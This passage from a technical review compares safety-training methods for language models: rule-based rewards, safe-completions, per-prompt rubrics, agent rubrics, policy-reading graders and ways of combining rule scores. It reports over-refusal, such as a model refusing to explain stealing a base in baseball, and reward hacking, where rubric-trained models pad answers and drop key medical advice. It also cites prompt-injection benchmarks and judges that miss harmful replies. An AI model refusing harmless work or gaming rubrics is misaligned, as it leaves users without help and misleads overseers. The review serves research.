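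Part of the reason is that the safety figure appears to include replies to harmless requests, which are unlikely to be unsafe whatever the training. The percentages and their standard errors fit a total of about 330 responses per model, but only 70 requests called for refusal. With that total, the helpful-only model gave about 21 unsafe responses and the rule-based model about 9. If all of these were replies to the 70 requests that called for refusal, the helpful-only model handled 70% of those requests safely, the human-data model 100% and the rule-based model 87%.

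Recalculating F1 from these figures gives 81.7 for the helpful-only model, 91.7 for the human-data model and 91.8 for the rule-based model. The rule-based model's lead over the human-data model shrinks to 0.1 points, while its lead over the helpful-only model grows. The true figures depend on how many unsafe responses came from harmless requests, which Mu and colleagues do not report. Because the lead over the human-data model depends so much on the denominator, it is weak evidence that the rule-based method is better overall.

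The WildChat test avoids the problem because the moderation model had flagged all of its prompts as unsafe. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified 1.2% of the human-data model's responses as unsafe, compared with 4.8% of the rule-based model's. Under the grader's own propositions, the rates were 0.2% and 4.0%. The rule-based model was still much safer than the helpful-only model, whose rates were 14.3% under Llama Guard 2 and 30.7% under the grader.

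The rule-based model's advantage was that it refused fewer safe requests, about 8 in the human evaluation compared with about 40 for the human-data model. For example, when a user asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the human-data model said it couldn't assist.

Few of those refusals can have come from XSTest, where the human-data model refused only 9 of 198 prompts. Most probably came from the 85 or so WildChat requests that the moderation model had flagged but the evaluators considered safe, and the human-data model seems to have refused more than a third of these. Over-refusal was therefore worst on real borderline requests, and a benchmark like XSTest, which consists of harmless questions with alarming words, can miss it.

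Neither kind of safety training clearly damaged other abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the rule-based model scored 74.4%, compared with 75.9% for the helpful-only model and 75.6% for the human-data model. The differences on three other tests, which covered science questions, common sense and word prediction, were also small enough to be noise.

### Comparing models that are equally safe

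A more cautious model may refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, so the human-data and rule-based models could be at different points on the same trade-off. Evidence that this trade-off is general is mixed. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a test of 32 models in which safety and over-refusal had a rank correlation of 0.89, but Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relation across 21 models. Showing that rules improve the trade-off requires comparing two models that are about equally safe.

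In the closest experiment to this, Mu and colleagues used hand-set weights on a medium-sized model, which took about 0.5% as much computation to train as the large one. With the weights multiplied by ten, the model was about as safe as the medium-sized model trained on human data but over-refused much less. This is better evidence for the rules than the F1 scores are, although the grader itself measured safety.

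The fitted weights led to fewer refusals but somewhat less safety than the larger hand-set weights. The fitting procedure does not set a maximum rate of unsafe answers. A developer who cares more about safety than about avoiding refusals might well prefer the hand-set weights.

Rules also helped when the underlying reward model was too cautious. Adding them to the human-data reward model reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data reduced it by 10 points and made the chatbot safer as well. A developer with a working human-data reward model therefore doesn't have to discard it. (For most of the medium models, the column headings in the appendix table of exact results contradict the text, so the smaller effects are hard to check.)

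The team also tested whether the rule-based model did well only because it used a few labels carefully. They cut the human data to 518 responses, the number they had labelled by hand for the grader, and trained another model. It did slightly worse than both the rule-based model and the full human-data model on safety and on over-refusal. This supports the claim that rules need less human labelling, but the comparison gives only a rough estimate, because different annotators labelled the two sets of 518 and the grader has knowledge from its own training that a small set of ratings cannot supply.

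### What shifted the balance

The remaining ablations, all on the medium model, show how much the outcome depends on choices other than the rules themselves.

A larger grader reduced over-refusal and left safety about the same, but the style of hard refusals did not improve steadily with grader size. With the smallest grader, the model mostly learned to refuse, and its refusals were in good style. With middle-sized graders, it refused less often but did not learn to refuse well. Only the largest grader achieved both. A developer who uses a smaller grader may therefore get a worse chatbot without seeing a lower score on a safety test.

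The main experiments trained the model on equal numbers of prompts that people had labelled as ones to answer and ones that called for a hard refusal. Changing that ratio improved either safety or over-refusal and made the other worse. Training on more of the safety prompts made the model safer but slightly increased over-refusal, and the largest improvement was in refusal style.

The style of soft refusals was initially poor. The training set had only about a quarter as many prompts calling for soft refusals as prompts the model should answer. Raising their number to match improved the style without harming the other safety results. A correct rule seems to have little effect if it applies to few of the training prompts.

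Mu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Fine-tuning on the synthetic ideal responses and then running reinforcement learning without the rules produced a model that was moderately safer than the helpful-only model but less safe than the one trained with the full method. Using the rules without first fine-tuning on those responses kept the model safe but increased over-refusal. Scoring safety prompts with the rules alone, without the helpful-only score, also increased over-refusal slightly.

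### Limits of the comparison

The internal tests used new prompts and replaced the fitted weights with yes-or-no answers, but they used the same grader propositions as the reward. On the hand-labelled responses, the large grader classified disallowed content correctly 96.9% of the time. Its error rate of about 3% is not much smaller than the safety gap between the human-data and rule-based models, and the team had tuned the grader's prompts on these responses.

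On WildChat, the rule-based model trailed the human-data model by more in the grader's scores than in those of the other two tools, the opposite of what one would expect if this overlap had favored the rule-based model. All three tools ranked the models in the same order. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) similarly found that Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool gave different safety scores but ranked training methods the same way.

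Automatic judges miss many of the same harmful responses, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examined Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Jev gave a very low probability of harm to 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, when about 3 would be expected if the two judges' errors were independent. All three chatbots could produce harmful responses of this kind without lowering any automatic score.

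Human evaluation should catch some of it, but the evaluators were researchers on the team. Knowing the written policy helped them apply it consistently, but it also means the results measure agreement with the policy as its developers understood it, which may differ from what an outsider would call safe. The evaluators may also have recognized the models even with the names hidden, since the rule-based model refuses with the identical sentence in two of the published examples: "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request."

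Each reinforcement learning score is an average over five checkpoints near the end of training. Averaging smooths out fluctuations within a run, but a second run might have scored differently. The large rule-based and human-data models differed in their fine-tuning examples as well as their rewards, so the main results compare two complete training recipes rather than the rewards alone.

The study's most important limit for a comparison with cost models is that none of its models used one. The human-data model learned from a single reward model that mixed safety ratings with helpfulness comparisons, an arrangement that Dai and colleagues designed Safe RLHF to replace. A separate cost model with a Lagrange multiplier might have reduced the human-data model's needless refusals, perhaps without making it less safe. Mu and colleagues show that rules can improve on ordinary RLHF in one respect,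 but not whether rules would improve on a constrained cost model trained on the same labels.

### Tests by other groups

No one seems to have published a direct replication. Outsiders have the hand labels and the code for fitting weights, but not the chatbots, the reward models or the human ratings. OpenAI announced plans for more ablations and human evaluations. Other researchers have borrowed parts of the method. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), for example, adopts the "style of rule-based rewards" but gets its safety and compliance scores from a guard model. *AutoRule* (2025) reports that rule-based rewards improved instruction following, which is not a safety task.

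Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) ran the closest independent test in *QA-LIGN*. They had language models draft 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and used the answers as the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. For comparison, they trained the same model with DPO on pairs in which Meta's safety-trained Llama wrote the preferred response.

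| Training | Unsafe responses, six standard tests | Unsafe responses, HarmBench attacks | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 100 steps | 18.7% | 51.8% | 0.7% |
| DPO, 100 steps | 34.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
| DPO, 800 steps | 18.4% | 43.0% | 6.5% |

The results resemble those of Mu and colleagues. The model trained with explicit questions made the fewest needless refusals, while the best-trained alternative was at least as safe, and clearly safer against the HarmBench attacks. Training for the same number of steps does not mean using the same amount of compute, since the judge has to answer many questions about each response. Unlike the DPO models, the question-trained model also drafted, criticised and revised its response before answering, so the reward may explain only part of the difference. The DPO data came from another model's responses, so the test does not compare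 rules with human labels.

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, obtained a smaller effect in the same direction. In their method, a language model records attributes of each prompt and response, such as whether the user asks for step-by-step instructions, and eight fixed rules convert these records into a verdict. The verdicts determine which response DPO treats as preferred. Over five training runs on 465 pairs, refusals of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones fell from 45.2% to 40.8%, and refusals of toxic prompts fell from 86.1% to 85.0%. The model still refuses far too many of these harmless prompts, though 465 pairs is very little training data.

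Rewarding a model based on very few questions can make it much safer. Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using Jev's answers to one question about harm and one about refusal, plus a helpfulness score on ordinary prompts. This reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 28.7% to 3.3% or less and required no trained reward model.

Explicit rules do not prevent over-refusal by themselves. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training for a 501-billion-parameter model in which a judge decided whether each response answered, refused or redirected the request. A response failed if it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of refusing harmful requests by 8.3%, relative to its earlier level, but lowered the rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%. Later merging this model with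 one trained for other skills reversed much of both changes.

Reflection AI trained on five harmful prompts for every harmless one, whereas Mu and colleagues used equal numbers of requests that the model should answer and requests that called for a hard refusal. Their ablation suggests that Reflection AI's mix would cause more over-refusal, but Reflection AI did not test other ratios. In an earlier trial with the same data and method, increasing the model's size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7% but also lowered the pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1%.

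## Severity scores, prompt-specific rubrics and rules for agents

Under the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues, the request alone determines whether the chatbot should refuse. This works badly when the same question could come from a hobbyist or an attacker. For example, Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model whose safety training taught it to either answer or refuse, for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more sinister.

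### Scoring the answer by its potential for harm

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, scores the response instead of classifying the request. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match, replacing a test of whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing with a test of whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may now describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but may not give usable instructions. The request still matters only if the user states a clear intent to cause harm, in which case the model should refuse to give even general information.

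Training has two stages. For the fine-tuning examples, a reasoning model reads the written policy for the prompt's harm category and chooses between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The examples then leave the policy text out of the prompt, so the model in training has to learn the policy itself. During reinforcement learning, two reward models score the final response, and the reward is their product:

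$$r = h\cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and between 0 and 1 for a borderline or minor violation. The helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1, is high if the response does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. The scores below are invented examples for a request that calls for only a general answer.

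| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General answer with one usable detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General answer with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A bare refusal earns almost nothing here, whereas a reward for refusing correctly would give it full marks. The severity scale also scores a minor violation above a serious one, so training rewards the model for making an unsafe answer less detailed even before it learns to avoid unsafe answers altogether. The disadvantage is that the safety score is again a single number. Although it is based on a written policy, a score of 0.5 does not show which line of the policy the response broke.

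### Safe-completions against refusal training

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completions. The architecture, the other training data and the amount of safety training were the same for both. Each version gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

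The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, its helpfulness was more than a point higher on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3.

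Human judgements are more informative. Three to five reviewers compared responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The researchers who evaluated rule-based rewards, by contrast, applied their own team's policy.

| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
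| Controlled experiment, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled experiment, the share of responses that reviewers rated plainly unsafe was a third lower with safe-completions. The share for GPT-5 was half that for o3. GPT-5's safety score from the automatic grader was also higher than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in architecture, data and general ability, so only the controlled experiment isolates the effect of the safety training. The two models in that experiment differed in both fine-tuning examples and reward, so the contribution of the severity scale is unknown.

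Severity differed most clearly on 620 prompts related to dangerous biology. A grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A model could lower this percentage by giving many more mildly unsafe responses, but GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses overall. In the controlled experiment, the two versions were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

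### A separate rubric for each prompt

A rubric written for one question can list everything a good answer should contain, which a policy for a whole harm category cannot do. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object, with a constitution setting criteria before anyone has seen the prompt and a rubric adapting those criteria to the prompt.

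Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this on medical and scientific questions. A language model reads each question with a reference answer and writes a list of criteria, 7.5 on average. Criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and a grader sets $c_j$ to 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The language model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a likely mistake), and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

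The rubric below uses those weights, but the criteria and responses are invented. In the example, a user asks whether mixing bleach and vinegar would clean a bathroom better.

| Criterion | Weight | Warning and alternative | Bare refusal | Warning, then mixing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the mixture releases toxic gas | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suggests a safer way to clean | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
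| Says what to do after exposure | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Avoids giving mixing instructions | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The best answer scores highest, but the dangerous one scores more than twice as high as the refusal. For the refusal to score above the dangerous answer, the weight on avoiding instructions would have to exceed 2.0, the sum of the other three weights.

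This rubric rewards a response for avoiding a mistake. A negative criterion would instead subtract points for making one, and the language model writes pitfalls this way, with weights of −1 or −2. Putting negative weights straight into the formula shrinks the denominator. With −0.9 for giving mixing instructions, the weights add up to 1.1 and the best answer scores 1.55. If the positive and negative weights cancelled, the formula would divide by zero. Gunjal and colleagues therefore reword pitfalls positively for training. Dividing by the positive weights alone would also work, giving 0.85, 0 and 0.55 in the example. These scores differ from those of the reworded version only by a constant and a change of scale. Gunjal and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt and in its standard form rescales the differences,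 so either version should train the model in the same way.

The sign of a criterion is easy to get wrong. One of the published medical rubrics gives −1 for failing to mention a risk. A published science rubric, however, gives −1 to the statement that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, which, read literally, subtracts a point from answers that avoid the error. A person reading the rubric can at least spot such a mistake.

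Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
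| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference answer accounts for much of the improvement. The researchers describe even their weakest rubrics as significantly better than rating against a reference, but a lead of 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts does not support that claim. HealthBench also uses rubrics to score answers, which favours models trained with rubrics, though training with rubrics also improved results on a multiple-choice science test.

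For these results, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This did better overall than adding up separate verdicts, so the strongest version lacked the itemised record that makes a rubric easy to check. A fixed list of four general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

For safety, the most important result is that removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a response will make. Safety rubrics depend heavily on such predictions, but these experiments did not test harmful requests or refusals.

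### Choosing rules from a large pool

Instead of writing new criteria for every prompt, developers can keep a large pool of rules and choose from it. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, GPT-4 drafted 400 safety rules, and a filter kept the 100 that overlapped least. Llama 3 70B then rated responses against every rule. For a prompt $x$ with responses A and B, each rule $u_i$ gets a selection score:

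$$\big|\psi_i(A)-\psi_i(B)\big|+\gamma\,\mathrm{sim}(x,u_i)$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the rating under that rule, from 0 to 1, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how close the rule's meaning is to the prompt's. The method keeps the five rules with the highest scores and prefers the response with the better average rating on those five.

The difference in ratings removes rules that both responses follow equally well, since these don't help to choose between them. The similarity term makes irrelevant rules less likely to be selected. In one of the researchers' examples, a conversation is about putting out a workplace fire, so a rule on sexual harassment does not apply. Suppose the grader's ratings under that rule differ by 0.3 through error, while the ratings under a fire safety rule differ by 0.2. If the similarities are 0.1 and 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the harassment rule scores 0.35 and the fire rule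 0.50. With a small $\gamma$, the harassment rule would score higher because of the error.

Rating every response against 100 rules is slow, so the researchers trained a small model on 63,000 pairs to predict directly which five to use. The method chooses these rules by comparing two responses, so it cannot score a single response during reinforcement learning. Instead, it labels comparisons that are used to train an ordinary reward model. As in Constitutional AI, this loses the verdicts on individual rules.

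The researchers further trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 1,000 labelled pairs, then tested it on the safety part of RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the right response higher.

| Source of the labels | Questions to refuse (136 pairs) | Harmless questions with alarming words (250 pairs) | All safety pairs (740) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.2 | 96.4 | 92.7 |
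| GPT-4's preference, without rules | 79.4 | 96.0 | 93.4 |
| Five random rules | 79.9 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| All 100 rules | 81.6 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| Five selected rules | 91.2 | 93.2 | 95.1 |

The model trained with selected rules had the best safety score on the leaderboard in January 2025. But almost all of its improvement came from one group of questions that call for refusal, where it got 19 more pairs right. It got eight more pairs wrong on harmless questions with alarming words. When the researchers relabelled 5,000 human comparisons, the overall score also rose, from 91.2% with the human labels to 93.7%, while the score on the harmless questions fell from 94.0% to 89.6%. Selection seems to have made the reward model stricter as well as more accurate, and a chatbot trained on it might refuse too often.

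The researchers trained two small chatbots with this reward model. The smaller one's average score on SafetyBench rose from 54.2% to 56.8%, and the larger one's rose from 76.7% to 77.4%. SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, so it does not measure over-refusal.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* leaves the choice to the model being trained, which looks up rules before it answers. In tests, models sometimes made up rules and presented them as retrieved. Such responses therefore receive a reward of zero, and each faulty lookup subtracts 0.4 from the reward.

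### Scoring an agent's actions

An agent, a language model that acts through software tools, can delete a user's files and then write a perfectly harmless message about it. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, therefore score the full record of what an agent did. GPT-5.1 writes each training task with a rubric covering up to four dimensions:

- *Tool use*: whether the agent calls the right tools, in a safe order.
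- *Arguments*: whether the inputs it gives those tools are correct and contain no private data.
- *Response*: whether its final message is safe.
- *Helpfulness*: whether it completes a legitimate task.

Each dimension contains yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent called a particular tool or passed on a password. A guard model checks whether the agent refused, and ordinary programs check the other criteria. Anyone can rerun a program and get the same verdict, which is not always true of a language model grader.

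If $p_i$ is the weighted share of criteria that the agent meets in dimension $i$, that dimension's score is $r_i=2p_i-1$, which runs from −1 to 1. The rubric reward is the weighted average

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

with weights that depend on the type of task:

| Dimension | Harmful task | Sensitive task | Benign task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Arguments | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
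| Response | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

An agent that fails every tool-use criterion on a harmful task and then writes a proper refusal scores $(-3+0.5+2.5)/6=0$, while refusing without calling a tool would earn 1. An agent that refuses a benign task fails only on helpfulness and scores about −0.33. Developers can mark a criterion as strict, so that breaking it gives the whole dimension a penalty score. An unfinished run gets −0.5. A final response with no reasoning loses 0.6, because the model might otherwise learn to skip its reasoning.

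Loye and colleagues trained on 2,353 tasks, 2,000 of them harmful. They compared the rubric with two simpler rewards on the same tasks. One used fixed rules about whether the agent refused and which tools it called, and the other used a guard model's verdict of safe or unsafe. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Lower is better in every column except the last, which measures how accurately the agent calls tools on ordinary tasks.

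| Reward | Agent-SafetyBench (varied failures) | InjecAgent (attacks hidden in tool results) | AgentHarm (harmful requests) | AgentSecurityBench (attacks in the prompt) | Average risk | Tool-calling accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.1 | 5.5 | 52.9 | 91.3 | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| Fixed rules | 29.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 24.2 | 80.8 |
| Guard model | 31.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 67.0 | 26.0 | 79.2 |
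| RUBAS | 16.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 47.3 | 15.9 | 79.5 |

The advantage was smaller on the larger Qwen3-14B, where the average risk was 24.8 with the rubric and 26.4 with fixed rules, a gap that another training run could reverse. On GLM-4.7-Flash, both simpler rewards reduced tool-calling accuracy to zero, whereas accuracy with the rubric was 71.0%. The rubric also lowered the average risk from 37.1 to 28.2, but attacks in the prompt succeeded as often as before. Its most consistent benefit was on ToolBeHonest, a test of hallucination in tool use, where it beat both simpler rewards on all three models. On Qwen3-14B, however, its lead over the guard model was small (58.6 against 57.3).

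Leaving out one dimension at a time showed what each contributed. On Qwen3-8B, the full rubric gave a safety score of 84.1%, which is 100 minus the average risk. Safety fell to 72.1% without the response criteria and to 78.4% without the tool-use criteria. Removing the argument criteria raised safety to 90.3% but cut tool-calling accuracy by 3.8 points. Perhaps those criteria mostly teach the agent to complete calls correctly, so without them it completes fewer calls and does less harm.

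Programs can apply a criterion exactly as written, but the criterion may be wrong. Loye and colleagues had people revise the rubrics for 200 tasks, and the revised rubrics were generally stricter, mainly because the generated criteria had been too permissive or too vague. They also chose between fixed and generated weights using the same benchmarks they report results on, which may slightly inflate those results. The training tasks are synthetic, so the results may not carry over fully to agents with real users and live tools.

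### Graders that read the written policy

A conventional safety classifier, like a cost model, infers the policy from labelled examples without being given its text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two downloadable models that take a written policy as input along with the content to be classified, so a developer can change the standard by editing the policy. The models follow the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements under a policy.

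These graders are convenient but still make many mistakes. OpenAI tested graders by giving them several policies at once and counting a success only when they judged the content correctly under all of them. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports success rates of 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. Accuracy on a single policy must be higher. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a grader that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right about 47% of the time. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, so labelled data remains worthwhile for a harm whose definition is stable.

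Reading a policy is slow, too. OpenAI says safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches, and it uses small classifiers to decide what Safety Reasoner should check. *LPG* (2026) reports that guard models that write out their reasoning run more than ten times slower than those that don't, and tries to reduce the delay by compressing some of the reasoning into the network's internal states. These figures come from moderation. In reinforcement learning, a grader would have to read the policy for every response it scored.

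Newer models return more detailed verdicts. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a numbered list of rules and names the ones an agent broke, which is close to checking propositions. Its 4-billion-parameter version judged 89.30% of cases correctly on one benchmark and 71.82% on another. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a grader to pick the relevant policies from a library of 30, with 358 clauses in total. Its developers advise against relying on it alone in high-stakes uses, because its decisions depend on whether the supplied policies are complete and correct.

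### What the laboratories said in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Fortune (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying that models need to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Some firm rules remain, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Mu and colleagues instead wanted rules narrow enough for a grader to answer yes or no.

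OpenAI still judges outputs against written policies. In a 2026 safety report, it says its main measure is whether a response contains anything the relevant policy disallows. It also warns against comparing scores between reports because its policies and graders change over time. A higher score may therefore reflect a looser policy or a different grader rather than a safer model.

Laboratories say less about how such verdicts become rewards. Reflection AI was fairly specific about the judge it used for its Beam model. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean new policies, new graders or new weights. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. The reward for this behavior could not depend only on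 the response, because the same explanation may be acceptable for one user and not for another. The grader would also need to know whether OpenAI had flagged the user.

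## Combining many verdicts by sums, products, gates and constraints

A rule set or rubric produces many verdicts on each response, but the training algorithm needs a single reward. The weighted sum in rule-based rewards and the constraint in Safe RLHF are mathematically more similar than they appear.

### A rule's weight is a multiplier that never moves

Suppose $\phi_k$ is the grader's probability that an unwanted proposition is true of a response, and the developer wants the average of $\phi_k$ to stay at or below $b_k$. The Lagrangian is

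$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\sum_k\lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi_k]-b_k\big)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R-\sum_k\lambda_k\phi_k\Big]+\sum_k\lambda_k b_k$$

If the multipliers are fixed, the last sum does not depend on the model, so training maximises $R-\sum_k\lambda_k\phi_k$, which is a rule-based reward with weights $w_k=-\lambda_k$. A weight of −3 on disallowed content therefore acts like a fixed multiplier of 3. For a wanted proposition, such as an apology, the constraint applies to its absence, so a weight of +1 acts like a fixed multiplier of 1 on missing apologies.

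A fixed weight on a rule also implies a limit on how often the model may break it. Let $v$ be the rate at which the model that maximises the weighted sum breaks the rule. Any other model that breaks the rule no more often must have an equal or lower average reward, because otherwise its weighted sum would be higher. The trained model therefore has the highest average reward possible under a limit of $v$, but the developer learns $v$ only after training.

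With a constraint, the developer sets the limit and training adjusts the weight, called a multiplier. It rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model complies. Mu and colleagues instead fit their weights to rankings before training, so those weights stay the same however often the chatbot breaks a rule, and they continue to discourage violations that have become rare.

The fixed penalty used by Pandit and colleagues lies between the two, because its weight never changes but it applies only while the average cost is over the limit. They prove that a large enough weight keeps the excess within a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, exceeding the limit can raise the reward by at most $R_{\max}$, so a weight of $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ is enough. With a maximum reward of 5 and a tolerance of 0.05, that weight is 100. In practice they use a moderate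 weight without this guarantee. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, argues against relying on large penalties when violations are rare and earn high reward, because the reward becomes numerically unstable. It enforces rules against such violations outside the reward.

### Ten rules, one badly broken

In this invented example, a grader scores each response on ten rules, and each score is the probability that the response follows that rule. One response scores 0.95 on nine rules and 0.05 on the tenth, a ban on weapon-making instructions. A mediocre response scores 0.80 on every rule, and a clean one scores 0.95. The gate sets the reward to zero if any score is below 0.5 and otherwise uses the arithmetic mean.

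| Response | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule badly broken | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Mediocre on every rule | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the weapon instructions above the mediocre response. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, reverses that order. The geometric mean is also more sensitive to the grader's certainty. If the broken rule's score falls from 0.05 to 0.001, the arithmetic mean barely changes, while the geometric mean drops to 0.48.

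A constraint limits the average cost over many responses. Suppose the cost is 1 minus the score on the weapons rule, the limit is 0.10, and every response is either clean or like the broken one. If one response in 20 is broken, the average cost is 0.095, which is within the limit, so the multiplier falls and the weapon instructions may eventually go unpenalized. If one in five is broken, the average is 0.23 and the multiplier rises. But if the cost were based on the mean score across all ten rules, one broken response in five would give an average cost of only 0.068, which is within the limit.

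To train Sparrow with reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues took the arithmetic mean of the rule scores, rescaled it and added it to the rescaled preference score. To choose among eight candidate responses, they instead multiplied the geometric mean of the rule scores by a preference factor between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 for a response of average appeal.

Even with this product, a high preference factor can outweigh a broken rule. If the rule-breaking response above had a preference factor of 0.8, it would score 0.57, while a clean response of average appeal would score 0.48, so Sparrow would show the user the rule-breaking one. Adding rules further reduces the effect of a single low score on both the arithmetic and geometric means. With Sparrow's 23 rules, one score of 0.05 among scores of 0.95 gives an arithmetic mean of 0.91 and a geometric mean of 0.84.

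### When extras pay for a missed essential

Reinforcement learning can make this kind of compensation much worse, because it searches for the easiest way to gain points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this with medical rubrics. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a weighted sum of criteria. Its score on detailed rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

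The trained model's answers were about four times as long, and the important advice was often hard to find. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required a clear referral.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test made almost no difference, because no criterion forbade it.

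Their remedy is to sort the criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. How much a criterion earns then depends on the others in its group, whereas in a weighted sum it always earns the same amount. For example, in a group of three criteria worth three points in total, meeting one criterion earns 0.75 points on average if the model independently meets each of the other two half the time, and 2.43 points if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if the response does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

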